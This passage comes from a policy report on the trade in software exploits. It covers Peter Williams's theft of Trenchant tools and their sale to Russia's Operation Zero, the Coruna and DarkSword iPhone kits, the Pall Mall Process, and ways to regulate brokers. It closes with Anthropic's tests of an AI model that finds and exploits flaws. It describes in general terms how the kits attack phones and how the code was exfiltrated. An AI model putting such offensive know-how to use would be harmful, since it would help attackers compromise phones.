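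Section 202c of the German criminal code also punishes preparation. It forbids people to produce, obtain, sell or pass on a computer program whose purpose is to commit the offence of spying on or intercepting data, if they do so to prepare such an offence. The maximum sentence is again two years.

Researchers challenged Germany's section 202c soon after it took effect in 2007, fearing that it would outlaw ordinary testing tools. The Federal Constitutional Court refused to hear their complaints in 2009, but its reasons narrowed the law. The law covers a program only if someone wrote or altered it to commit computer offences, and that intention must show in the program itself or in how the author distributes it. Potential criminal use is not enough. People who obtain malware to test systems with the owner's permission are not preparing an offence.

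An exploit refined to work silently on other people's phones fits the German definition better than a general testing tool does. The seller can argue that the exploit's purpose is lawful surveillance, since the underlying offence covers only unauthorised access. That argument is convincing if the customer is the German police acting under a court order, but less so if it is a foreign agency with no authority over the person it hacks. German courts have not settled this question, and the FinFisher prosecution did not depend on it because the charges concerned export licences.

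### Limits on former intelligence staff

Soon after the 2021 agreement, Van Grack and Folio reported that a congressional committee had backed restrictions on former intelligence employees who work for foreign governments. Congress enacted a version of these restrictions in March 2022. People who leave designated intelligence jobs must now wait 30 months before working on matters such as national security, intelligence or internal security for a foreign government, or for a company that it controls or largely finances. Officials can waive this requirement in individual cases. After the 30 months, former employees must still report such work to their old agency. Congress later made the ban permanent for work on behalf of a few countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. People who deliberately break the rules can be imprisoned for up to five years.

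These limits are easier to enforce than the ITAR, because prosecutors do not have to show that a hacking system belongs on the Munitions List. But they would not have kept the three men out of DarkMatter. Baier and Adams had been at CyberPoint since 2012 or earlier, so a 30-month wait would have ended before they changed employers in January 2016. Gericke had never worked in American intelligence. The law might have stopped Baier and Adams earlier, when they joined CyberPoint to work for the UAE, unless officials gave them a waiver. It would not have affected the sale of the exploits, because it restricts where former intelligence employees can work and does not cover companies like Accuvant or researchers who learned their skills elsewhere.

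## Peter Williams, Operation Zero and the theft of American exploits

Peter Williams also left an intelligence agency for a private exploit firm, but the American limits on such moves did not cover him because the agency was Australian. Between 2022 and 2025 he stole eight hacking tools from his employer, L3Harris Trenchant, and sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker. The FBI obtained his contracts, so the court papers show how much Operation Zero agreed to pay for the tools and how much of that Williams received.

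### The thefts and the inquiry

Trenchant builds exploits for the United States and the other Five Eyes governments. L3Harris formed it in 2018 from two Australian firms, Azimuth Security and Linchpin Labs. Azimuth had sold the FBI the tool it used to unlock the San Bernardino shooter's iPhone. According to Lawfare, Williams worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's counterpart to the NSA, from about 2007 to the mid-2010s and later joined Linchpin.

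In April 2022 Williams opened an encrypted email account under the name John Taylor and wrote to Operation Zero. Prosecutors said he chose the broker because it paid the most on the open market. Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, which draws on the court papers, reports that Trenchant kept its code on an air-gapped network (one with no internet connection) and that Williams had "super user" rights to see every tool and activity log on it. He copied the tools to a portable drive at the company's offices in Sydney and Washington. He used his own computer to remove anything that pointed to himself or Trenchant, then sent the code to the broker.

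In October 2024, the month Williams became general manager, the FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its code. The company confirmed that a broker abroad was selling a component of one of its products. It opened an inquiry and chose Williams to oversee the person running it. The inquiry found no breach of the secure network, apart from one occasion when a former employee had connected an air-gapped device to the internet.

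In February 2025 Williams told a Trenchant developer over a video call that the company suspected him of working for another firm and was suspending him. Trenchant later fired the developer. He learned from colleagues that the company thought he had stolen Chrome exploits. He denied this, saying he worked only on iPhone exploits and had no access to the Chrome ones. Prosecutors said Williams stood by while the company blamed the developer for Williams's thefts, but they did not say Williams had framed him.

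Williams knew that the FBI was running its own investigation, but in June 2025 he signed another contract with Operation Zero. He sent the code days before he met the agents on 2 July. He told them that an insider had probably copied the tools from the network to a portable device, as he himself had done. The agents interviewed him again on 6 August. After about an hour they showed him his contracts and the receipts for his cryptocurrency payments, and he confessed.

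Williams pleaded guilty that October to two counts of stealing trade secrets, each with a maximum of ten years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. Prosecutors asked for nine years. On 24 February 2026, Judge Loren AliKhan sentenced him to seven years and three months. CyberScoop reported that neither Trenchant nor L3Harris was accused of wrongdoing in the case.

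### What Operation Zero agreed to pay

Williams signed a separate contract for each tool under the name John Taylor. Prosecutors called them Items 1 to 8 and never said publicly which products the tools attacked. Operation Zero generally paid a lump sum once it had confirmed that the code worked, and owed further payments if the code kept working or Williams updated it. These terms resemble those in the Hacking Team emails. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* gives many of the details.

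| Tool | Date | Agreed price | Known terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | April 2022 | About $240,000 | Extra payments after testing and for updates |
| Item 2 | December 2023 | $2 million | |
| Item 8 | June 2025 | $500,000 | $300,000 at first, then two payments of $100,000 |
| One of the eight | Not public | $10,000 a month for support | At least three months |

The three prices total $2.74 million. All eight contracts were worth a little over $4 million, so the other five tools must have averaged roughly $250,000 each. Williams probably had to do little work for the support fee, because Trenchant's engineers would have been updating the same tools for the company's own customers, and he could steal the updates too.

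Operation Zero advertised much higher prices. In September 2023 it offered between $200,000 and $20 million for some mobile phone exploits, and in March 2025 it offered up to $4 million for a chain of exploits against the messaging app Telegram. Williams's best contract was worth $2 million, a tenth of the 2023 maximum. According to the court papers, however, that amount was consistent with a reward Operation Zero had advertised that September, so the broker was willing to put at least one of its advertised prices in a contract.

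Williams received about $1.3 million for all eight tools, less than a third of the agreed total, so he cannot have collected the whole $2 million for Item 2. He probably lost the last two payments for Item 8, worth $200,000, because he confessed. About $2.5 million more went unpaid for other reasons. Software makers may have fixed some of the flaws, which would have stopped the later payments, or Operation Zero may not have paid what it owed. Williams would have had little legal recourse, because he had sold stolen tools under a false name to a broker in St Petersburg.

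Zero Day said Williams might have received more than $1.3 million, because the early court papers mentioned only upfront payments. The government has since treated that figure as the full amount. Trenchant paid him more than $2.25 million over the same years, so the thefts increased his income by a little over half.

### The $35 million loss

Prosecutors put Trenchant's loss at $35 million, about 27 times what Williams received. The figure came from Williams himself, who confessed when the FBI confronted him and estimated that the theft of Items 1 and 3 alone had cost the company about that much.

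Such a gap is plausible because Trenchant could sell the same tool to several governments and charge them for years of maintenance. If every Five Eyes government had bought both tools, $35 million would come to $3.5 million per tool for each government. Williams, by contrast, sold copies to one broker and had no development costs to recover. The theft could also make a tool less valuable to Trenchant's customers, since a Russian agency with a copy could learn to recognise the tool on its own networks. The Justice Department said the thefts had a significant impact on those customers but gave no details.

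The $35 million figure was still one man's estimate, and the court ordered much less. It had planned a closed hearing in May 2026 at which Trenchant and L3Harris would argue for damages. It cancelled the hearing and amended the judgment to order $10 million in restitution to the two companies, Zero Day reported. Because the companies' evidence is sealed, outsiders cannot tell whether it supported only a smaller loss or the parties compromised.

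Zero Day includes the $1.3 million in its total of $11.3 million in restitution. But the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* describes the $1.3 million as forfeiture, which takes the proceeds of a crime from the criminal, while restitution compensates the victim. Williams also forfeited cryptocurrency, watches, jewellery and the $1.5 million house in Washington on which he had put down $300,000 that June.

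### Why the charge was theft

Under American law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because other people don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. A zero-day fits this definition unusually well, since it loses much of its value once the software maker learns of the flaw. Trenchant's air-gapped network was good evidence of reasonable steps. Prosecutors also had to show that Williams meant to benefit someone other than the owner and knew the theft would harm the owner, but they didn't have to show who had used the tools or against whom.

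The same statute, the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, contains a more serious offence with a maximum sentence of 15 years. It applies when the thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agent. Operation Zero openly advertised the Russian government as a customer, so Williams must at least have known that the exploits might reach it. His lawyer argued that the broker also had commercial customers, and that prosecutors had no evidence that Williams "knew or intended" a resale to any government. The lawyer told the court that if prosecutors had believed he knew, "this case would involve different, more serious, charges".

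That is an inference by a lawyer seeking a shorter sentence. Prosecutors have not explained their choice, and they had other reasons to accept a plea to the lesser offence, including that a trial would have forced them to discuss the tools in much more detail. Even at the sentencing, the judge closed part of the hearing so that Trenchant and the intelligence agencies could describe the harm in secret.

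Prosecutors would have had more difficulty proving secrecy under the older Espionage Act, which protects information about national defence. Williams's lawyer said that the tools were unclassified "commercial products" that Trenchant could sell to any customer without government permission. The Justice Department said they were meant only for the United States and selected allies. Both statements could be true if the restriction came from Trenchant's own policy. Unclassified information can still count as defence information if the government guards it closely, but prosecutors would have had to prove to a jury that it had done so with these tools.

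The export rules on intrusion software exclude most finished exploits, so an export charge might have depended on whether Williams had also sent delivery software or technical notes, or knew that a Russian military or intelligence agency would receive the tools. A lawyer from the Justice Department's export-control section worked on the prosecution, which suggests that the department at least considered such a charge. Prosecutors could not bring a sanctions charge because the United States had not yet sanctioned Operation Zero when Williams dealt with it.

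Judge AliKhan considered the wider harm despite the choice of charge, saying that stealing from a company that sells such software to governments "necessarily implicates national security".

Whether selling an exploit involves theft depends on who owns it, regardless of the buyer. Employees can steal code they wrote themselves if their employer owns it, and the court papers suggest that Williams had written some of the code he sold. Freelancers who find a flaw in their own time own the secret, so selling it is not theft. A researcher who independently finds a flaw that Trenchant already holds has not stolen it either.

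A freelancer who has already sold an exploit exclusively is in a weaker position. Selling it again might be theft of the first buyer's trade secret if the contract transferred ownership, but looks more like a breach of contract if the buyer only received a license.

Sellers who haven't stolen anything can still be liable for helping a customer hack, but prosecutors have to prove what the seller knew. Since February 2026, prosecutors have had a much simpler case against an American who sells to Operation Zero.

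### The sanctions of February 2026

On the day of the sentencing, the US Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero, whose legal name is Matrix LLC, and its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk. It also sanctioned five associates:

- Special Technology Services, a company Zelenyuk set up in the United Arab Emirates;
- Marina Vasanovich, his assistant;
- Azizjon Mamashoyev;
- Advance Security Solutions, an exploit broker that Mamashoyev runs in the Emirates and Uzbekistan;
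- Oleg Kucherov, a suspected member of Trickbot, a criminal gang responsible for ransomware attacks on American hospitals.

MeriTalk's *Treasury sanctions Russian exploit broker Operation Zero* adds that the Treasury accused the group of offering rewards for exploits against American software.

The Treasury acted under a 2015 executive order on malicious hacking. The State Department separately sanctioned Zelenyuk, Operation Zero and Special Technology Services under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act. This was the first time the government had used the Act, according to Baker McKenzie's *US sanctions Russian zero day exploit broker for theft of trade secrets*.

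The Act covers foreigners who have knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, significant theft of Americans' trade secrets. The theft must also seriously threaten national security, foreign policy or the economy, and must have happened on or after 5 January 2023. The 2022 sale of Item 1 therefore does not count, but Williams kept stealing until 2025. The Act works well against brokers because the government does not have to show that they hacked anyone.

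It is less clear what Zelenyuk knew. Zero Day notes that Operation Zero may not have known who John Taylor was or where he worked. The U.S. Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) repeats the statutory test but gives no evidence on this point. It says Zelenyuk probably set up the Emirati company partly to avoid American sanctions on Russian bank accounts.

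The Act lets the government choose among several penalties for companies. The State Department chose to freeze assets and to restrict currency exchange, bank transfers, American investment and large loans from American banks. Most of these add little to the Treasury's own freeze, which already prohibits nearly all business with Operation Zero.

Suppose a researcher in Texas now sells Operation Zero a self-made iPhone exploit for $2 million. If the researcher knows that the sale is illegal, the maximum sentence is 20 years in prison, the same as Williams faced for his two counts combined. The Treasury can also impose a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the deal, here $4 million, without proving that the researcher knew about the sanctions. Neither penalty depends on whether the exploit was stolen, needed an export licence or was used.

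The prohibition applies to American citizens, permanent residents and companies, and to anyone in the United States. Williams, an Australian, moved there on a work visa in July 2023, so the prohibition would have covered at least his contracts for Items 2 and 8 if the sanctions had existed then.

Americans who sell through a middleman still risk violating the sanctions. The Treasury's freeze extends to any company at least half owned by sanctioned people, even if that company is not on the list. An American who sells to an unfamiliar broker in Dubai without asking who owns it could therefore owe a civil penalty if the owner turns out to be Zelenyuk.

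As with Intellexa, a foreign seller with no American business mainly risks being sanctioned too. The Treasury sanctioned Mamashoyev and Kucherov for giving Zelenyuk material support. A payment through an American bank could also bring a foreigner's sale within the American rules. Sanctions may make it harder for Operation Zero to attract sellers in the West, but they affect a Russian seller who takes cryptocurrency and has no plans to travel much less.

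### Signs of resale

While Williams was still selling to Operation Zero, he discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold. He then sold the Russians at least one more tool. The Treasury says Operation Zero resold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user, whom it has not named.

Operation Zero says it works only with the Russian government and Russian companies. That is hard to reconcile with the South Korean discovery, or with the Emirati company Zelenyuk set up, which the State Department says he expected to do business in Asia and the Middle East. The simplest explanation is that Operation Zero or one of its customers passed the code on, but the public court papers do not show what route it took, or whether the South Korean firm was the foreign broker that the FBI had warned Trenchant about.

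### Coruna, an iPhone kit with three known users

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026), published a week after the sentencing, describes a set of iPhone exploits that had spread much further. The set contains 23 exploits that form five complete chains. Together they work against iPhone software from version 13 (September 2019) to version 17.2.1 (December 2023).

Coruna attacks phones through malicious web pages. When someone opens one, hidden code identifies the phone's model and software version. The code stops if the owner is browsing privately or has turned on Lockdown Mode, Apple's high-security setting. Otherwise it loads an exploit for that version of the browser, then others that escape the sandbox and take over the core of the operating system.

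Google saw three groups use the kit in 2025. In February it caught parts of an exploit chain that a customer of an unnamed spyware company was using against selected targets. That summer it found the same code on many hacked Ukrainian websites, including those of online shops and industrial equipment suppliers. A suspected Russian espionage group had put it there to attack chosen iPhone users in one area.

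At the end of the year, criminals operating from China placed the complete kit on a very large number of fake websites, mostly about finance. They attacked any vulnerable iPhone that opened one of the pages, regardless of location, and searched it for cryptocurrency wallets and the phrases that unlock them. Google learned the developers' names for the exploits, and probably for the kit, from a debugging version the criminals left online.

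Apple had fixed the newest of the browser flaws in January 2024, more than a year before Google first saw the kit in use. By then the kit could not get into an up-to-date iPhone, but it was still useful to criminals, who could attack thousands of people and profit from the few who had both old software and a cryptocurrency wallet. Google doesn't know how the kit passed from one group to another but thinks its spread suggests "an active market for 'second hand' zero-day exploits".

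### Did Trenchant build Coruna?

Google did not identify the developers. It noted that they had documented the exploits at length in native English, while the criminals' additions contained messages in Chinese.

iVerify, a phone-security company that had been tracking the Coruna kit separately, was the first to claim that it is American. iVerify's *Coruna Executive Summary* (2026) states without qualification that the United States built the kit and that someone later leaked or stole it and resold it. iVerify's co-founder Rocky Cole, a former NSA employee, said in an interview that this was the best explanation so far but not a definitive one. Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026) also presented it only as a possibility.

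A week later, TechCrunch's *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) reported that Trenchant had built at least part of the kit, citing two anonymous former employees who knew the company's iPhone tools. One said that Coruna was "definitely an internal name of a component" and that many of the details Google had published were familiar. The other confirmed that some of them came from Trenchant. L3Harris did not respond to TechCrunch, which could not establish how much of the kit Trenchant had built.

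Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) summarises this as a report that Coruna is "definitely of US origin". The evidence is weaker than that, because the former employee was sure of the name but not of where the whole kit came from. The bird names of several exploits, such as Cassowary and Terrorbird, are a smaller clue, because Azimuth, one of the firms that became Trenchant, had called its San Bernardino tool Condor.

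Two of Coruna's exploits use flaws from an earlier spying campaign, which the Russian security company Kaspersky revealed in June 2023 and called Operation Triangulation. The campaign had hacked the iPhones of dozens of Kaspersky employees. Kaspersky's Boris Larin at first told TechCrunch that the shared flaws proved little, since details of both had long been public and anyone could have used them.

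After examining the code, Kaspersky (2026) changed its view. It found that one of Coruna's exploits for the core of the operating system was an updated version of the one used against its staff, and that the other four shared the same underlying framework. It concluded that the same author had written them all and had kept developing the kit after the campaign became public. Shared code is much better evidence of a common author than use of the same flaws, but it doesn't show who the author is, and Kaspersky has not said. In 2023, Russia's security service blamed the NSA for hacking iPhones in Russia.

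The former employees' accounts and the code make it likely that Trenchant wrote at least part of Coruna. No public evidence shows that Williams leaked it. Prosecutors have not said which products the eight tools he stole attacked, and Google mentions neither him nor Trenchant.

The evidence for a link is mainly the timing and where Coruna turned up. Williams sold Trenchant's tools to a Russian broker from 2022 to 2025, and a Russian group was using Coruna by the summer of 2025. Kaspersky found references in the code to iPhone software from late 2023, so Williams would have had to deliver the latest parts around then or later. This is possible because his contracts included payment for updates. Patrick Gray, who hosts the security podcast Risky Business, said he thought Williams had leaked the Triangulation kit, but based this on "bits and pieces" of information that he did not specify.

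The first Coruna user that Google saw was a customer of an unnamed spyware company, not a Russian agency, which is harder to reconcile with this account. If the company was Trenchant, the customer may have been a Five Eyes government that had bought the tool legitimately. If it was another company, the kit was already circulating before Google saw Russians using it. Someone could also have stolen Coruna from one of Trenchant's customers, as Joshua Schulte stole the CIA's tools.

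### DarkSword and the spread to criminals

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026), published two weeks after Google's Coruna findings, describes another iPhone exploit kit with several owners. The kit chains exploits for six flaws, some of them zero-days, and works against iOS 18.4 to 18.7. Nobody has publicly linked it to Trenchant.

Google found DarkSword in use against people in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine from November 2025. The attackers in Turkey and Malaysia used tools from PARS Defense, a Turkish spyware company. The attacker in Ukraine was the suspected Russian group that had used Coruna. Each group Google described installed a different implant after the break-in, which suggests that they had acquired DarkSword separately and added their own software.

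They also seem to have had different versions. PARS Defense's copy worked on version 18.7 in November, but the copy the Russian group was still using the following March worked only up to 18.6. The group attacking Saudi users had a faulty copy that did not reliably choose the right exploit for the phone. A buyer who pays the developer for updates would be less likely to have these problems, so some of the groups may have got DarkSword second-hand. Google reported the flaws to Apple in late 2025, and Apple had fixed them all by version 26.3.

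Criminals have since made much wider use of both kits. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026), an investigation for the advertising-security company Confiant, describes an operation that buys online advertisements and attacks the iPhones of people who tap on them. Roshan and Stein linked it to more than 480 web domains between May and November 2026, with targets in over 47 countries. The operators used exploits that others had written, from the Coruna and DarkSword families.

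That November, criminals accounted for most of the iPhone spyware detections in a security report covered in AppleInsider's *Malicious ads can infect vulnerable iPhones without a single tap* (2026). Detections probably exaggerate the criminals' share, because indiscriminate attacks are easier to catch. The problem was still serious enough that WhatsApp announced it would require people with vulnerable iPhone software to install an update, according to The Hacker News' *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS as Website-Based Malware Attacks* (2026).

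## The Pall Mall Process and proposals to regulate the trade

iPhone exploit kits such as Coruna and DarkSword have passed between spyware customers, Russian spies and criminals in several countries, beyond the reach of any one government's export rules or sanctions. Britain and France are leading the main attempt at an international answer. In February 2024 they invited governments, companies, academics and campaign groups to a conference at Lancaster House in London. The declaration issued there, which the UK government's *The Pall Mall Process* (2025) reproduces, began the Pall Mall Process.

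The process covers "commercial cyber intrusion capabilities", which include exploits, spyware and hackers for hire. British intelligence estimates that about 100 countries have bought such capabilities (Panagiotopoulos, *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?*, 2026). The process does not cover tools that governments build themselves, such as the NSA's EternalBlue.

### What the Code asks of governments

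Delegates from 45 states and international organisations met in Paris in April 2025, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *Pall Mall Process* (2025). The meeting produced a voluntary code, the UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025), which addresses governments as both regulators and customers of the trade.

Under the Code, governments acting as regulators should weigh the risk of repression before they license an export, and license sales only to a specific end user for a defined lawful purpose. Italy now supports the Code, but its old authorisation for Hacking Team, which covered 46 countries at once, would not have met that standard. Governments should also look for ways to prosecute or sanction people who profit from irresponsible use, help victims seek redress, and discourage former government hackers from selling their skills to abusers. The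 *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (Brockmann, 2026), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, is intended to help the Code's supporters with licensing.

As buyers, governments should check their suppliers' security and human rights records and consider barring irresponsible suppliers from public contracts. They should record how they authorise the use of hacking tools and let an independent body review it. They should also have a procedure for deciding what to do with newly discovered flaws, such as the United States' Vulnerabilities Equities Process.

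Much of the Code's wording is weak. Of its 47 recommended practices, 17 ask governments only to explore opportunities to act, including the one on barring irresponsible suppliers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Next phase of Pall Mall Process begins* points out that the Code does not forbid governments from buying high-risk spyware or require them to tell software makers about the zero-days they buy.

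### Who supports it

The list published in April 2025 names 25 supporters, including the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea. By July 2026 there were 27. Poland, Hungary and Greece signed despite their own spyware scandals. Israel and India, which both have companies in the trade, were still not taking part that July. Alexandra Paulus of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs called Spain's absence "striking".

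China, Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are also missing from the April 2025 list, along with Saudi Arabia and Mexico, both of which have bought Pegasus. NSO Group, Operation Zero and Crowdfense are therefore all based in countries that are not on the list. Australia, Canada and New Zealand, the other three members of the Five Eyes and among the closest American allies, are missing too.

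### Guidelines for companies

The Code said little about how companies should behave, so Britain and France held a public consultation. It drew 68 responses, 27 of them from private companies in the United States, Europe and the Middle East. On 11 November 2026, at a conference attended by representatives of 43 countries, fourteen governments adopted guidelines for the industry, as Martin reports in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* (2026). The fourteen included Britain, France, the United States, Germany, Italy and Japan.

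Companies that develop, sell or finance hacking tools should vet their customers, build in technical safeguards and monitor for abuse. They should stop sales and support when there is a credible risk of serious misuse, and "consider" remedies for victims. They should also keep checking who can use their products, according to Starks (2026) in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*.

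Access Now and other campaign groups had asked for compulsory kill switches, which would let a company disable its product remotely. A kill switch could work for Pegasus, because NSO runs part of the system. It would do little to control an exploit sold on its own, because a buyer who has the code can remove the switch. For the same reason, the guidelines as a whole suit spyware companies better than exploit brokers.

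### How a voluntary code could affect purchases

The Code and the guidelines are not legally binding and contain no penalties. Supporters do not have to report what they have done. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, an American research organisation, told Starks that there is no clear way to track national measures. Paulus doubts that governments with weaker intelligence agencies will ever accept a mechanism to hold them to account, because they consider the tools they buy important to their security.

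Any pressure on sellers will have to come from governments that refuse to buy or to license exports. Suppose a spyware company has ten European customers paying $7 million each, which was NSO's standard European price from 2018 to 2020. A government known for hacking journalists then offers it $10 million. The company gains $3 million by accepting if one European customer leaves over the deal, but loses $60 million if all ten do. The Code could help governments coordinate a threat to stop buying, although so far it recommends only that they explore doing so.

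Companies differ in how much they fear losing Western customers. NSO has long tried to get off the American Entity List, but Intellexa kept finding buyers while under sanctions. Recorded Future's *From Pegasus to Pall Mall* predicts that the industry will split, with some companies serving the Code's supporters and others serving governments at high risk of abusing the tools. A split would make the supporters' purchases more respectable but would do little to protect journalists targeted by the other governments.

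Some critics think the process makes matters worse. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a former UN special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, told Panagiotopoulos that it moves governments from denying that they use spyware to embracing it. Martin reports that others have accused Britain and France of trying to restrict other states' access while promoting their own industries. But governments were buying spyware long before 2024, and Paulus says that drafting the Code made some of them debate the use of spyware for the first time.

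### Restraint or a larger supply

Human rights advocates want binding limits because harm often follows a lawful sale, as it did with Pegasus. *Tackling Spyware Abuse* (Amirfar, 2026) calls for an enforceable international framework. Gayatri Khandhadai of the Business and Human Rights Centre wants clear limits on use, binding conditions in government contracts and a duty to notify victims. *Curbing the proliferation of commercial spyware starts at the demand-side*, which PubAffairs Bruxelles reprinted from the Dutch institute Clingendael, argues that government buyers should show restraint first.

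DeSombre Bernsen worries instead that the United States will run short of exploits while China secures them. She finds that China trains far more hackers at home and is increasingly recruiting in East Asia and the Middle East, while the United States relies on foreign talent that its purchasing rules make hard to hire. She recommends hacking clubs and competitions, bigger budgets, and legal protection for security researchers. She also suggests exposing malicious sellers' exploits so that software makers can fix the flaws, while recruiting more responsible sellers.

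Both sides want governments to know their suppliers and to punish some sellers, but they disagree about which customers should disqualify a seller. DeSombre Bernsen is mainly concerned about China, but much of the documented abuse involves governments friendly to the United States, such as Saudi Arabia and the UAE. A larger American supply of exploits would not protect activists in those countries, and might endanger them if the same companies were also free to sell there.

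### Registering and certifying brokers

Roberts and colleagues propose requiring brokers and resellers that bid for government hacking contracts to disclose their suppliers, investors, subcontractors and parent companies. Official company registers would also list owners, senior managers, former names and the countries where a firm may operate. A voluntary certificate would give brokers with a good record faster export licences for low-risk sales and a better chance of winning contracts. The Bureau of Industry and Security would run the scheme in the United States, and the Export Control Joint Unit would run it in Britain.

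These rules would have forced a firm like IRIS C2 to disclose who owned it and where its exploits came from before it won a contract. But researchers often use brokers to keep their names from customers, and a government file of exploit suppliers would be an excellent target for foreign spies. Researchers might prefer a broker in Dubai who keeps no records. Governments could limit this risk by restricting access to the file. Not knowing the suppliers is also risky, because an agency may then buy an exploit that Russia already has.

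The United States and Britain could apply these rules to their own contractors without anyone else's agreement, but brokers with other customers could ignore the rules or move part of their business elsewhere. In 2017 the Israeli spyware company QuaDream set up a reseller, InReach, to promote its products outside Israel and bypass European export rules, according to Roberts and colleagues.

Compulsory licensing would go further by making it an offence to broker exploits without a licence, even for private customers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy fears that the Code's mention of controls on researchers could lead to restrictive licensing that hampers defensive work. A law could avoid some of that harm by requiring licences only from people who sell exploits for use in attacks, and by exempting reports to software makers. It would still give the state a list of everyone in the trade,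 as China's draft cybercrime law would.

### A government-sponsored broker

DeSombre Bernsen proposes placing an official broker inside a federally funded research centre, an organisation that works for the government under outside management. The broker would buy exploits from small firms and individuals who cannot meet the requirements for direct contracts.

For example, a freelancer might get $100,000 for an exploit that costs an agency at least $750,000. If the official broker paid $400,000 and charged the agency $500,000, the freelancer would earn four times as much and the agency would save at least $250,000. The broker would have to cover testing and maintenance from its $100,000 margin, so the savings might be smaller. The broker could also notice when two agencies were about to pay for the same flaw.

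The obvious danger is theft, since one dishonest employee at a central broker could take far more than the eight tools that Peter Williams stole from Trenchant. However, copies already pass through several private middlemen, and a public body could store exploits separately and limit who sees them. A harder problem is that better pay would encourage more people to find flaws and keep them secret. The government could offset this by sending every purchase through the full equities process, but it would lose some sellers.

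American agencies would probably use the broker if it saved them money, and foreign governments would have no reason to change their behaviour. Sellers would have a reason to move towards the United States if the broker could buy from foreigners.

### Excluding firms that sell to hostile states

Governments could also refuse to buy from any company that supplies a hostile state. Executive Order 14093 already makes American agencies consider a supplier's other customers, but only when they buy complete spyware, so covering exploits would require a new rule.

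Sellers can misstate who their customers are, as Vupen did, or may not know who they are. A written condition would still give an agency grounds to stop paying instalments, and knowingly lying to win a federal contract is a crime. The condition would deter an established contractor more than a freelancer selling one exploit under a false name.

The effect of denying government contracts to companies that supply hostile states depends on which states governments consider hostile. American and British agencies would readily exclude suppliers to Russia and China, but their regular contractors seldom sell there openly, so little would change. Excluding suppliers to the UAE or Saudi Arabia would affect more companies, but fewer governments would do it because both countries are security partners of the West. Small agencies with only one or two possible suppliers would be tempted to make exceptions.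 Companies that lost Western contracts could turn to the Gulf, where some of the best-paying brokers and customers are.

### Buying every flaw and publishing it

Dan Geer, then security chief at In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that works for the CIA, made a more radical proposal in a speech at the Black Hat conference in August 2014. He said the United States should offer ten times any competing bid for a vulnerability, then publish what it bought so that software makers could fix it.

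The first year might be affordable. Ten times Crowdfense's whole 2024 budget of $30 million would be $300 million, about 1.5% of the Pentagon's latest request for cyberspace activities. Outbidding ten brokers of that size at the same multiple would take about 15% of the request. The total would then grow, because such prices would attract new researchers, and a seller could ask a friend to make an inflated bid. Programmers might also plant flaws in their own products to sell.

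Geer's plan works only if flaws are scarce. Buying and fixing 40 of a product's 50 serious flaws would leave an attacker with little to find, and many of the 40 would be ones other governments were already using. The same purchases would hardly matter if the product had 50,000 flaws. The evidence on scarcity is mixed. The low rediscovery rate in the RAND study suggests that different governments hold different flaws, but the study of browser bounty programmes suggests that fixing flaws makes attackers' work harder.

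American agencies would also have to give up every exploit they bought, along with any of their own that used the same flaws. An agency that needs access to a Chinese official's phone may find this unacceptable. Supporters can answer that the fixes would protect American officials' phones too, and that agencies would still have n-days.

Geer's proposal needs no cooperation from other buyers, and none of them would pay sellers more. Some sellers would refuse to deal with Americans, but Geer argued that they would have to sell quickly to someone else, before another researcher found the same flaw and sold it to the United States. China's ban on foreign sales would still keep Chinese researchers from selling to the United States.

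### A ban on sales

A complete ban would make it illegal to sell an exploit for any purpose other than fixing the flaw. Prosecutors would not have to prove what a seller knew about the customer's plans, and the ban would end arguments over whether a particular exploit is a controlled export. If the United States and its allies joined, the market would also lose many of its best customers.

The governments best placed to enforce a ban are among the biggest buyers. Under a ban, governments would have to build all their exploits themselves, which would be easier for the NSA than for a small country's police. Police who could no longer buy exploits would probably press companies to weaken encryption for everyone, as the FBI tried to make Apple do before the bureau found a seller. Supporters of a ban could reply that courts and legislatures can refuse such demands in public, whereas exploit sales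 usually happen in secret.

A ban on selling exploits would almost certainly not stop Russia from buying them, and China would keep its domestic supply. Brokers could move to the UAE, where Crowdfense and associates of Operation Zero already do business, and researchers could follow them or sell to them anonymously for cryptocurrency. A ban limited to complete spyware would be easier to enforce, because spyware companies need offices, support staff and customers who pay for years. However, it would have little effect on the trade in single exploits.

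## Exploits built with AI: what has been shown

AI systems now do much of the work of building a first-rate exploit, while proposals to license brokers or ban sales rest on the assumption that only a few people can build one. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers, so that they could fix their software first.

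### How Anthropic tested Mythos Preview

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes about a month of tests on a model that Anthropic had not trained specifically for hacking. The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and asked the model to find a vulnerability. Many copies ran at once, each on a different file, starting with the files most likely to contain flaws. Each copy read the code, ran the program to test suspected flaws and wrote up anything it found, with a proof of concept. Another copy then judged whether the flaw was real and important. People chose the software and set up the process, but rarely stepped in again until contractors checked the most serious reports.

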